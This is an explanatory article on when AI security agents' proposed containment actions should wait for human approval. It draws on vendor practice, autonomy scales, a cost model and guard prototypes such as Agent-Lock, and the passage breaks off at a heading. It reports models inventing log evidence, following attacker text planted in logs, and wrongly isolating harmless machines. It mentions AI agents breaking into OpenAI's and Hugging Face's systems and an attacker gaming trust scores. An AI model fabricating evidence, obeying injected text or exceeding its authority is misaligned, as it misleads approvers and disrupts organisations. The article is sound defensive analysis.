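# Human approval of containment actions in semi-autonomous security systems

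## What is a containment action, and why ask a person first?

A containment action limits a cyberattack while it is still happening. Examples include cutting an infected laptop off from the network and disabling a stolen user account. Security staff used to choose these actions themselves. Increasingly, an AI system investigates the warning signs and proposes an action, which software then carries out either immediately or only after a person approves it.

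These staff work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its systems for attacks and respond to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts at several levels of seniority. Junior analysts sort incoming alerts (triage) and pass serious cases to colleagues who investigate in depth. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and search for attackers who have not triggered an alert.

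An alert is a message from a monitoring tool that something looks suspicious, such as a sign-in from an unusual country or a program contacting a known criminal server. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an event, which is anything observable that happens on a computer system, from an incident, which actually or imminently endangers information or systems. Analysts spend much of their day on false positives, which are alerts that turn out to be harmless events.

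Once an alert looks real, three kinds of work follow: investigation, containment and repair. Investigation establishes what happened and how, mostly by reading logs, so it disrupts little. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Repair comes last, when staff remove the malware, close the hole that let the attacker in and restore the damaged systems. These categories overlap. Nelson and colleagues list disabling a breached account under repair, while the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, count revoking privileged access as containment. In most such cases, the classification depends on timing. Disabling an account is containment if the attacker is still using it.

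Containment is difficult because it changes live systems before anyone fully understands the incident. CISA tells responders to weigh the effect on services, how long the measure will last and how it may affect the evidence. It also warns against alerting an attacker before responders have found the attacker's other footholds.

### Five actions and whom they hurt

Isolating a computer cuts its network connections, so malware on it can no longer receive orders, send out stolen files or spread to neighbouring machines. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the computer stays connected to Microsoft's security service, which continues to monitor it, and staff can reconnect it to the network at any time. If the alarm was false, one employee temporarily loses network access. The damage is greater when more people or machines depend on the isolated machine. Isolating a server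 that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting many virtual computers on one physical one, takes all those virtual computers offline too. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* gives another example, the domain controller, which checks sign-ins for a whole organisation. An action's blast radius is the number of people, machines and services it affects if it is wrong.

Disabling an account stops anyone from signing in to it, including its rightful owner. In most cases, an employee locked out by mistake loses a morning and has to call the help desk. But some accounts, called service accounts, are used by programs such as a payroll job or a nightly backup. If a service account is disabled, the job that relies on it fails, and a failed payroll job might go unnoticed until payday.

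Revoking sessions cuts off people who already have access to an account. After a sign-in, most online services open a session, a period during which they treat the browser or app as already identified. The service issues tokens, strings of data that the app presents in place of the password, so a thief who copies them does not need the password. An access token lasts a short time, and a longer-lived refresh token lets the app obtain new ones.

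Revocation invalidates a user's old tokens. Entra ID, the sign-in service behind Microsoft 365, does this by rejecting tokens issued before a set time. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how a Microsoft component wrote a new "valid from" time into a user's account, which forced a fresh sign-in. An access token already issued may still work until it expires, and an attacker who also knows the password can sign in again, so responders often reset the password too. A mistaken revocation is usually a minor problem for one person, who signs in again, but a much bigger one for the help desk if it affects the whole company at the start of a workday.

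The remaining two actions concern the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses computers use to reach one another. DNS uses two kinds of server. A resolver looks up names for an organisation's staff and machines. An authoritative server publishes the organisation's own records, which other computers use to find its website and mail server.

Blocking a domain means setting the resolver to refuse lookups of a hostile name. Malware that looks up its controller under that name gets no answer, and an employee who clicks on a phishing link to it reaches nothing. CISA notes that attackers often move to new domains between campaigns, so the benefit may not last. A mistaken block affects everyone who uses the resolver, and the name may belong to a supplier or to a cloud service on which half the company's software depends. Addington sketches a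 similar error, in which an AI agent mistakes the address of a Microsoft update server for a malicious one and blocks it at the firewall, disrupting security patches for the entire enterprise. In another of his examples, the agent blocks the organisation's own DNS server to stop an attacker smuggling data out inside lookups, which stops the smuggling but also disables nearly everything else on the network.

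Blocking DNS changes freezes edits to the organisation's own DNS records but leaves all lookups working. An attacker who has taken over the account that manages those records could otherwise point the website at a copy, or divert incoming mail and use it to reset passwords elsewhere. Any record the attacker has already altered stays wrong until someone corrects it. If the freeze is a mistake, visitors notice nothing at first, but it obstructs engineers who need to move a service to a backup site or prove ownership of a domain to renew a security certificate. If they can't do so in time, their customers are affected too.

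### From scripts to agents

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. Addington divides the history into three generations. In the 2000s, staff wrote scripts, short programs in languages such as Perl or Python that each did one task. Scripts needed constant maintenance and did not account for the state of the systems around them. For example, a script that blocked an address would block it regardless of who owned it.

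The second generation, from about 2015, was SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A SOAR platform runs playbooks, which fix in advance what happens when a given kind of alert arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the example of isolating the source of an event in the network. It distinguishes SOAR from SIEM (security information and event management) platforms, which gather logs and raise the alerts. It also says that automated actions can complement human responders but do not replace them. Playbooks are predictable but, according to Addington, they fail when an attack unfolds in a way their writers did not foresee.

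AI agents are the third generation, which he dates from 2024. An agent is a large language model with access to tools. It queries logs, chooses the next query based on what it has found, and can then recommend or run a response. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes such a system in its own security team. The staff debated whether to give it playbooks and found that it did better with a goal, a set of tools and some freedom, even though it may then investigate the same alert differently on different days. The share of alerts that proved to be false positives fell from roughly one in three to 7%. The team was still working out how often the system caught things that analysts missed, and how often analysts caught things that it missed.

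Anthropic describes triage and investigation. An agent that also suggests containment writes a proposal, which is a structured request to carry out one containment action on a named target, with its evidence. This changes when a person can review the action. Somebody could read every branch of a playbook before it ran, so a kind of approval had taken place weeks earlier. An agent writes its proposal only after the alert arrives, so nobody has reviewed it. The proposal may rest on a fact the model invented. An attacker may also have caused it, because logs contain text that outsiders can write, and a model can follow an instruction hidden in that text as if it were genuine. Addington therefore treats the agent as an untrusted proposer, whatever its reasoning looks like.

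In a semi-autonomous system, some containment actions run immediately and others wait for an approver, the person entitled to accept or reject a proposed action. The approval gate is the point in the software that a waiting action cannot pass without a valid approval. Addington uses the term "bounded autonomy" for a similar arrangement, in which low-risk, reversible steps run under a policy and ambiguous or high-impact ones go to a person. He argues that if a person had to review every decision, the agent would be "merely a recommender system" and its speed would be wasted.

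A single product can take some containment actions automatically and leave others to a person. Microsoft lets its Defender software isolate employees' workstations without asking, but only for a limited time, and staff can release them. It leaves isolating a server to an analyst.

### Too late, or wrong

Requiring a person's approval reduces the risk that a wrong action causes an outage, but increases the risk that a correct action comes too late.

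The 2013 theft of some 40 million payment-card records from the US retailer Target involved both errors. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), compiled from press and expert accounts, on 30 November the attackers installed malware for moving data out of the network, and FireEye's detection software raised urgent alerts. The security team did not react, and did not let the software delete the malware automatically. Data began to leave on 2 December, and Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department ten days later.

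Target's staff were slow to act, and they also misjudged the early activity. According to the Star Tribune, Target said they had evaluated it and decided it needed no immediate follow-up. They had also kept automatic deletion off, as did the vast majority of FireEye's customers, according to two security specialists cited in Reuters' *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* (2014). The function was known for flagging harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. Keeping it off guarded against mistaken actions, but Target was harmed because it acted too late.

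The time available can be very short. Microsoft reports that during an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender selected isolation 102 seconds after the first detection and had the machine off the network 26 seconds later. Microsoft argues that waiting for human approval could have given the attacker time to steal credentials and establish a lasting foothold. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells Defender, and nobody can rerun the attack with a human approval step to test the claim.

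Even a correct containment action can disrupt a business. Computer Weekly's *Co-op shuts off IT systems to contain cyber attack* reported that in spring 2025 the British retailer shut off back-office and communications systems to fend off intruders. The shutdown left shelves bare. In BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, people claiming to be the hackers complained that it had also stopped them from planting ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. They also claimed responsibility for the attack on Marks & Spencer, which still could not take online orders nearly three weeks on. Criminals' claims are unreliable, but Co-op's faster recovery is consistent with this account.

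Containment actions can go wrong even when no AI system is involved. On 6 February 2025, an employee of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was handling a complaint about one phishing site and switched off the gateway to the company's entire R2 storage service. Every customer operation on R2 failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers found the cause half an hour after the mistake but could not reverse it with their usual tool, because that tool depended on R2. Cloudflare's remedies included requiring a second person to approve unusual shutdowns and adding software that prevents anyone from disabling the company's own internal accounts.

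Automation caused similar confusion that April. Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens by mistake and invalidated them as a sensible precaution, but the procedure also generated false alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros found his account blocked on a Saturday morning, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported lockouts at various organisations. An approver who saw only the words "leaked credentials" might well have blocked the same accounts, so asking a person first helps only if that person has enough information to disagree with the alert.

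Suppose an AI system finds signs of malware on an accountant's laptop. In a semi-autonomous system its proposal takes roughly this path:

1. The AI system writes a proposal that names the action (isolate), the laptop and the evidence.
2. Software checks the proposal against the organisation's rules and the current state of its systems, then refuses it, lets it run at once or sends it to a person.
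3. A proposal that needs a person joins the approval queue, where its recorded state is "pending".
4. An approver reads the evidence and accepts or rejects the proposal. If nobody answers in time, a default chosen in advance applies.
5. The executor, a separate service that holds the credentials the AI system lacks, confirms that the approval covers exactly this action on this laptop and that the facts behind it still hold. Then it isolates the laptop.
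6. The system tests whether the laptop is really off the network, and keeps a record of who decided what.

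## Which actions should wait for approval?

Few organisations would want the same approval rule for isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller, because a mistake with the laptop inconveniences one person, while a mistake with the domain controller can stop a whole company from signing in. Published schemes sort actions by some mix of reversibility, blast radius, the importance of the target, the strength of the evidence and the urgency of the attack. The first three affect how much harm a mistaken action does, evidence affects how likely a mistake is, and urgency affects how much harm waiting for a person could do.

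Reversibility is the hardest of these to define. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser offers a test in his Security Autonomy Matrix, a table in which an organisation records what its AI agents may do. He calls an action a Write if the AI could restore everything it changed, in the same system, without a copy saved beforehand, and a Delete if it could not. Isolating a computer is a Write because the AI can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a Delete because this erases the contents of its memory, which may be the only evidence of what the attacker did.

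The test gives odd results when used alone. Revoking a user's sessions would count as a Delete because the old tokens stay invalid, but the user can sign in again. Isolating a server that hosts forty virtual machines would count as a Write, even though it could disrupt all forty. Zeltser decides what a person must approve by considering blast radius and a looser sense of reversibility, which is whether staff can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. They can do this only if someone notices the problem. The help desk soon hears about a wrongly isolated laptop but may not hear about a wrongly disabled service account, even though re-enabling it takes only a few clicks.

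The more important the target, the more harm a mistaken or delayed containment action can do, so deciding whether the action should wait for approval requires an estimate of both harms. Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, describes critical assets as the systems that govern access, identity or sensitive data, such as domain controllers and the servers that manage encryption keys. A mistaken action against one of these systems hurts everybody who depends on it, and so does an attacker who controls it. Microsoft makes the second point about domain controllers, where it says even small risks matter.

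*Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, a product page from the security company CrowdStrike, gives 27 seconds as the fastest criminal "breakout time" of 2025, measured from an attacker's first entry to the move onto another machine. Most attacks leave more time, but an approver who has to read the evidence first can't reliably answer in 27 seconds.

### Why the AI's own confidence is not enough

A security team could use an AI system's confidence to decide which actions should wait for approval. Many systems produce a confidence score. Anthropic's internal platform, CLUE (short for "Claude Looks Up Evidence"), attaches one to every alert so that analysts know where to look first.

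A confidence score of 95% is informative only if someone has checked that about 95 of every 100 proposals with that score were right. Without that check, the score is only further output from the model that made the proposal. If the model has invented a fact or followed an attacker's hidden instruction, that error can also raise its confidence. Agents in a SOC read untrusted content all day. When an agent reads such content, Zeltser advises organisations either to require approval for costly or hard-to-reverse actions or to tighten the limits on what the agent can access or change.

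A measured error rate is better. For attack disruption, the Defender function that isolates workstations automatically, Microsoft defines confidence as precision, the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be real attacks. It requires 99% or more, measured on customers' real data, and tests each new detector in an audit mode before wide release. Microsoft classifies the alarms itself, so the figure depends on its experts recognising false ones. CrowdStrike advertises more than 98% accuracy for its triage agent, but this measures how often the agent agrees with CrowdStrike's analysts, so an alert that both get wrong counts as a success.

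A detector's precision on one network is also a poor guide to its precision on another. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) tested their research system on eight days of recorded sign-ins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team had staged attacks. The system had a precision of 0.91, so about one alarm in eleven was false. The share of false alarms would be higher on a network where attacks were rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90 of every 100 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. With 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, it raises 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 90%. With 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless events, it raises 1,000 false alarms, and its precision falls to about 8%.

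Even a perfectly calibrated score estimates only whether a machine is infected. It doesn't measure the disruption that containment would cause, which could be severe if the machine is the company's only DNS server.

### A cost comparison

A short calculation brings these considerations together. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real and *W* the harm done if the action is wrong. Let *L* be the extra damage an attacker does while a correct proposal waits, *r* the cost of the approver's time, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that approvers catch.

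Acting at once does harm only when the threat is not real, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Asking first always costs *r*. It also costs *L* when the threat is real, which adds *pL* on average. And some wrong actions still get past the approver, which adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*W*. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pL* + *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*W*

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

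***pL* + *r* > (1 − *p*)*cW***

On the left is the price of asking. On the right is the harm that approvers prevent by asking.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the threat is real with probability 0.95, approvers catch 80% of wrong proposals, delaying the response to a real threat costs $1,000, and a review costs $10. Asking for approval then has an expected cost of 0.95 × $1,000 + $10 = $960. If wrongly isolating an ordinary laptop costs $20,000, approvers prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800 of harm. This is less than the cost of asking, so the software should act at once. If wrongly isolating a domain controller costs $500,000, approvers prevent an expected $20,000 of harm, so the software should wait for approval.

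| Probability that the threat is real | Cost of asking | Harm prevented, laptop | Harm prevented, domain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | $920 | $1,440 | $36,000 |
| 0.95 | $960 | $800 | $20,000 |
| 0.99 | $1,000 | $160 | $4,000 |

Isolating the laptop should wait for approval until the probability passes about 0.94. Sentinel-RL's measured precision was 0.91, so a proposal from a system with that precision should wait even for a laptop. Isolating the domain controller should wait until the probability passes 0.997, so Microsoft's 99% standard would be high enough for laptops but too low for domain controllers. Microsoft does limit automatic isolation to workstations, although invented dollar amounts can't show that this limit is right.

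*L* is the weakest number here, because delay surely costs more on a domain controller than on a laptop. The domain controller checks everyone's sign-ins, so an attacker who controls it may soon control every account. With the other figures unchanged, acting at once on the domain controller is cheaper than waiting for approval if the delay costs more than about $21,000. Many organisations would put the cost higher, so this is the estimate they most need to debate. The answer also depends on the approvers. If they caught only half of the wrong proposals, the harm prevented on the laptop would drop from $800 to $500. If they accepted everything, asking them would add cost without preventing any harm.

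The rule's main omission is that an approver may wrongly refuse to contain a real threat. Target's staff made a similar mistake in 2013 when they misjudged the early activity. If approvers wrongly refuse containment for 2% of real threats, and each refusal leads to a further $100,000 of damage, the cost of asking rises by 0.95 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $1,900. This roughly triples the cost of asking about the laptop, to $2,860, so even a small rate of wrong refusals can add more to the cost than the delay does.

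The rule also treats each proposal as separate, but an AI system can repeat the same error many times. If it mistakes a routine software update for malware, it may propose isolating every computer that installed the update. Losing 400 laptops at once would do far more than 400 times the damage of losing one. Unlike a threshold on *p*, a cap on the number of automatic actions per incident protects against this.

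Often the easiest remedy is to change the action so that a mistake does less harm. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. If it moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, it can handle routine removals alone, but permanent deletion should wait for a person's approval. Similarly, when a critical machine is under attack, Microsoft automatically blocks particular kinds of traffic to and from the machine's address instead of cutting the machine off altogether.

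### Levels of automation

The idea of grading how much a machine does by itself comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people at MIT and elsewhere could control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. They described ten levels of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises the scale, which ends at level 10 with a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. The levels in the middle are the ones that matter for containment:

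- At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action.
- At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before it runs.
- At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human.

An approval gate is level 5, which means the action doesn't run until someone approves it. Level 6 may look almost the same on an approver's screen, but the action goes ahead if nobody responds. The two therefore differ greatly when nobody is looking at the screen, such as at three in the morning.

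Later researchers objected to a single scale. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. This describes a semi-autonomous SOC well, where the AI system gathers and analyses evidence unaided but waits for a person's approval before it acts. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* goes further and calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting", because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The paper argues for high levels of both. In a SOC, staff could keep control without approving every action in advance. For example, software could isolate workstations by itself, up to a fixed number, while staff could release any of them with a click.

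### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's matrix has five levels, which he adapted from the scale that the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars. At L0 (Manual) a person does everything. At L1 (Advisory) the AI recommends and a person acts. At L2 (Supervised) the AI acts, but only after a person approves each action. At L3 (Conditional) it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At L4 (Independent) people review its actions afterwards. The AI gains the most authority between L2 and L3, when it starts to act without approval for each action.

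An organisation assigns these levels to each kind of action, an idea Zeltser credits to the 2000 paper. He distinguishes Read, Write, Delete, Send (communicating with outsiders) and Spend, so one agent can read logs at L4 while every deletion waits for approval at L2. For each type of work, the table lists the person responsible, the actions that need approval, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision.

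Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers, which uses invented values, starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and the head of incident response must approve any that involves a server or more than five workstations. If isolations are accurate for a quarter, the organisation may raise the level to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter keep the level at L2 or return it there.

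The row also has an expiry date. If nobody renews it in time, every permission above L2 drops to L2, and people have to approve each action again until the responsible person reviews the record. A significant change of AI model also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its permissions under the old model. This rule makes sense while vendors replace their models every few months.

However, three months of accurate isolations may be weak evidence. If the SOC isolated thirty machines without a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, since a system with that error rate would get thirty in a row right about 4% of the time. Under the illustrative figures above, automatically isolating laptops is worthwhile only when fewer than about 6% of proposals are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, a team would need about fifty correct isolations in a row, which might take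 a small company years to collect.

The matrix is also only a record until software enforces it, and Zeltser says few products can hold one class of action for approval while another runs freely. Many organisations lack even that record. He cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

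### Sentinel-RL's three tiers

Sentinel-RL, built at Indiana University, has a simpler scheme. Tier 1 covers reading logs and other data, which the system does alone. Tier 2 covers reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, which runs automatically once a second AI agent, the critic, has checked the reasoning. Tier 3 covers actions the paper calls irreversible, such as disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network. An analyst must click a button before any of these run.

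Sentinel-RL classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible, while Zeltser's matrix classes it as reversible. Sentinel-RL also lists ending a live session as reversible, although a strict reading of Zeltser's test would make it a Delete. Zeltser has the better technical case on isolation, because staff can reconnect a computer. But Vallabhaneni and colleagues may have had the consequences in mind, since an organisation can't recover an hour spent without a vital server. Two organisations could therefore adopt the same policy, "people approve irreversible actions", and require approval for quite different actions.

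The paper is also inconsistent about which actions need approval. It describes an analysts' interface in which no change to infrastructure runs without a human click, which would put Tier 2 actions behind approval as well. The experiments do not resolve this, because they measured how well the system detected attacks and how fast it produced a recommendation, and the trained component chooses among investigative steps such as querying a directory or checking a firewall. The abstract reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, but the breakdown of that time ends when the recommendation reaches the analyst's screen. A real cycle would therefore take 6.3 seconds plus however long the analyst needed.

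### Microsoft and CrowdStrike

Microsoft lets administrators choose how much Defender may do on each group of computers, such as reception desks or the finance department. Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups* lists five settings: no automated response, three "semi" levels and full remediation. The semi levels require approval for changes in all folders, in all folders except temporary ones, or in system folders only. The folder is a rough guide to how much harm a change could do, because removing a file from the Windows folder can break a computer, but removing one from the downloads folder rarely does.

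The strength of the evidence also matters. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, an older guide, the system-folders setting lets Defender remove a file classified as malicious from an ordinary folder without approval, but a file classified as suspicious waits for approval in any folder.

These settings concern files, programs and services. Isolating a computer falls under attack disruption, where the names of the levels are misleading. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest semi level as one where all remediation actions require approval. But according to Microsoft's configuration guide, a semi level still allows attack disruption to act without approval. An administrator who chose "approval required for all folders" could therefore find a workstation isolated and no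 request in the queue. To prevent this for a whole group, the administrator has to select "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for all but a few devices.

Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) announced that the automated investigations for which the company had devised these levels would stop running separately in early September 2026. Its always-on antivirus software now does that work. The guides to the levels were written before the change, so a security team would do better to test what its setting does than to trust the label.

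Microsoft has recommended full automation for years. After making it the default for new customers, Microsoft began in 2021 to switch existing customers who had opted into previews to it. It reported that fully automated organisations had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed, and that some semi-automated organisations had stayed at high risk because actions were waiting for approval. This is real evidence that approval queues cause harm, but weaker evidence that full automation is better overall, because organisations that choose it may differ in other ways and a count of malware removed leaves out harmless files removed by mistake. Microsoft has become more cautious about domain controllers and similar systems, and now offers, in public preview, a way for customers to restrict which response actions can run on them.

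By default, CrowdStrike's AI analyst, Charlotte AI, takes no automated response actions until a customer sets them up, and the agents that come with it only produce information, summaries and recommendations. The customer decides which actions need approval, and CrowdStrike does not suggest which ones should.

The difference in defaults is smaller than it looks. Microsoft automates a short list of actions in response to attack patterns whose precision it has measured across many customers. CrowdStrike lets customers build their own agents, whose error rates can't be known before they are built, so it is reasonable for those agents to start with no authority. But if a customer never changes the default, every action waits for a person's approval, and CrowdStrike advertises on the same page that intruders can move on in 27 seconds.

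### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The companies that build the most capable models also use them to defend their own networks. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. The company is increasingly connecting these detections to "bounded automated responses", while people stay responsible for "the highest-impact decisions". OpenAI has good reason to want a fast response, as Brockman was writing after a group of AI agents broke into its research infrastructure and then into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

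This arrangement is broadly the same as Zeltser's or Microsoft's. Brockman does not say what the bounds are, which decisions count as highest-impact or who makes them. His advice to other organisations is more cautious than OpenAI's own practice. He suggests that they start with a read-only agent and have a person make every decision, then later allow the agent to close narrowly defined false positives by itself. The steps do not include automatic containment. He was bolder with his personal website, where he had ChatGPT reconfigure the DNS settings, but a mistake there would have done him little harm.

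Anthropic's system, CLUE, labels each alert as, for example, malicious or expected behaviour. It can query logs, internal documents and Slack messages to find out whether an odd event was planned maintenance. An investigation takes three to four minutes, compared with the hours an analyst might need, but that is still longer than the QNET attack took from detection to isolation. Waiting for approval would add to that time. Anthropic's account describes no containment actions and no rules for approving them.

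Neither company gives a threshold of evidence, a list of actions that run without approval, or a count of mistaken responses. Some of this secrecy is defensible, since an attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay below it. A count of mistaken responses would help an attacker much less, and other organisations could use it to estimate *p*.

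## How is a proposal checked before a person sees it?

Tests suggest that AI models often propose the wrong response. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four models in charge of 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker worked from a phishing email towards stealing data. The models could isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of its incidents and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%, with the other two models in between. Whenever the models acted, they found the real threat, but they also contained harmless machines and accounts. The instructions listed the containment tools with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Newer models may use them more sparingly.

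Software can catch some wrong proposals before they take up an approver's time. Which ones it catches depends on what went wrong.

### Invented evidence, stale records and hostile text

An AI system can invent evidence, or read more into a real log entry than the entry supports. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models bundles of log records from simulated attacks and asked how far each attack had got. The models could answer that the records were insufficient to tell. When that was the right answer, every model named a definite stage at least half the time, and the worst did so 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case it correctly concluded that an attack had reached the execution stage, but gave as evidence that the attacker's commands had run. The logs showed only that the server had started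 new processes, so an approver reading that explanation would be misled about the evidence.

Barnes found that only 38% to 54% of containment actions, depending on the model, came after the model had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target.

A proposal can also be wrong because it relies on incorrect records. Whether to isolate a server depends on what it does, who owns it and whether engineers are working on it that day. Most organisations keep these facts in an asset database, a staff directory and a calendar of planned changes, but people often update these records late. For example, a machine listed as a spare may have become a domain controller that morning.

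The third cause is text that an attacker has planted in the material the agent reads. In Barnes's test, crude instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the surrounding incident influenced an action in 15% to 25% of episodes.

### What a well-formed proposal contains

Agent-Lock, the prototype in which Addington puts his idea of bounded autonomy into practice, does not accept a proposal in free text. The AI has to fill in a form with fixed fields, known as a schema, so that ordinary software can examine each field separately. For the accountant's laptop, the form might look like this:

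| Field | Example | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a computer | Whether the organisation permits this action |
| Target | The accountant's laptop | Whether the laptop is in the asset database, and how important it is |
| Justification | Contact with a known criminal server | Very little, since this is prose for a human reader |
| Risk level | High | Whether it matches the organisation's own rating |
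| Preconditions | The contact appears in log entry 5592 of the laptop's monitoring tool; confidence 95% | Whether the entry exists, and whether it shows the contact |
| Rollback plan | Reconnect the laptop | Whether a command to reconnect it exists |

The preconditions matter most because each one lists a fact, the tool that recorded it, and the log entry where a program can look it up. The system can also recheck them after approval, just before the action runs.

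In Sentinel-RL, Vallabhaneni and colleagues require the agent to write a reversal script for every action, not just name a rollback plan. An analyst can run the script from the incident ticket with one click. But their list of irreversible actions includes wiping data, which no script can undo. If the model's proposal is mistaken, its reversal script may be too, so it would be safer for engineers to write and test the common scripts in advance.

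### How Agent-Lock reaches a verdict

Before the AI reads anything, Agent-Lock strips text that looks like instructions out of the log fields that outsiders can write, and labels each field with its origin. Once the AI has filled in the form, a rule engine made of ordinary code, with no AI, checks the proposal against a set of registers. The asset register ranks machines from Tier 0, the most critical, to Tier 3. The identity register records which accounts belong to executives, administrators or programs. The register of planned changes lists approved maintenance work, who approved it and which actions it allows. Other registers cover business hours, the disruptive actions already taken, the network connections that monitoring and sign-ins depend on, and how far to trust each source of evidence.

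The engine returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" runs the action at once, "block" sends an error back to the AI, and "escalate" pages a person, so approvers see only escalated proposals. The check took 54 milliseconds on average.

A series of actions can cause harm even if each would be acceptable alone. Agent-Lock limits disruptive actions per machine and per account in a given period, and escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. An agent could still take 180 medium-risk actions an hour without exceeding that rate, and a quota for each machine does not restrict how many different machines it isolates. Addington's sample proposal rates isolation as high-risk, so a count of medium-risk actions might not include it. A cap on isolations per incident, like the five workstations in Zeltser's sample row, would limit the total. A separate rule blocks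 any sequence that would cut off monitoring or the sign-in service.

The trust scores run from 0 to 1, and Agent-Lock keeps one for each field of each evidence source. After an action has run, the system records whether the evidence and the action turned out well, and updates the score:

**new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome**

The outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and η sets how fast the score moves. Suppose η is 0.1, a disruptive action needs a score of 0.8, and a source starts at 0.9. One bad outcome lowers the score to 0.81 and a second lowers it to 0.73, so the source can no longer support a disruptive action. Three good outcomes would bring it back above 0.8.

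Addington proves that bad outcomes can only reduce what the agent may do. Good outcomes can expand it. With the same figures, a source that starts at 0.5 passes the threshold after nine good outcomes, so an attacker who controls the source could leave it accurate for a while and falsify it later. The published procedure also updates scores only after an action the engine allowed. When an approver rejects a proposal because its evidence was false, the source's score stays the same, which wastes some of the best information the system gets.

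### What the test of Agent-Lock measured

Addington built 50 synthetic cases by adding invented log records to network traffic from a public dataset of attacks. Twenty were real threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, ten contained hostile text, and five contained forged logs that implicated the organisation's own machines. GPT-4 handled each case five times with no guard, five times with a check of only the proposal's form, and five times with Agent-Lock.

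| Result | No guard | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out (real threats) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations (harmless oddities) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations (hostile text and forged logs) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation here means that the agent carried out a destructive or incorrect action. The evidence is thin, although avoiding all violations while losing only four percentage points in correct actions looks like an excellent result. The five runs of each case probably resemble one another, so the zero violation counts are effectively based on about 30 distinct cases, too few to rule out a true violation rate near 10%. The same person also wrote both the cases and the rules. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might commit fewer violations without the guard, which would reduce the guard's benefit.

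The test also covered only the check of individual proposals. Nobody has measured the limits per period or the rule that protects monitoring and sign-ins. The test did not include stale records either, and Addington leaves them for later work. Agent-Lock copies the asset database every hour and may cache an entry for another 60 minutes, so it could act on a label that is almost two hours old.

When Addington switched off the trust scores, eight of the ten hostile-text cases succeeded. Those ten belong to a group of 15, so the system failed on at least 53% of the group. Yet in the table, the version that checked only the form, which also had no trust scores, failed in just 18% of that group's runs. Both numbers could be right if a case counted as a success for the attacker when it worked in any one of its five runs. Eight cases that each worked once or twice could give about 18% of the 75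 runs. The paper does not specify the counting method. If it was this one, the trust scores prevented far fewer bad actions than "eight out of ten" suggests.

The trust check in the sample code applies only to proposals to block addresses. It relies on the source that the AI names in its proposal and does not open the log entry, so a proposal based on an invented entry would pass if the AI attributed the entry to a trusted tool.

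### Protecting the most critical machines from everyone

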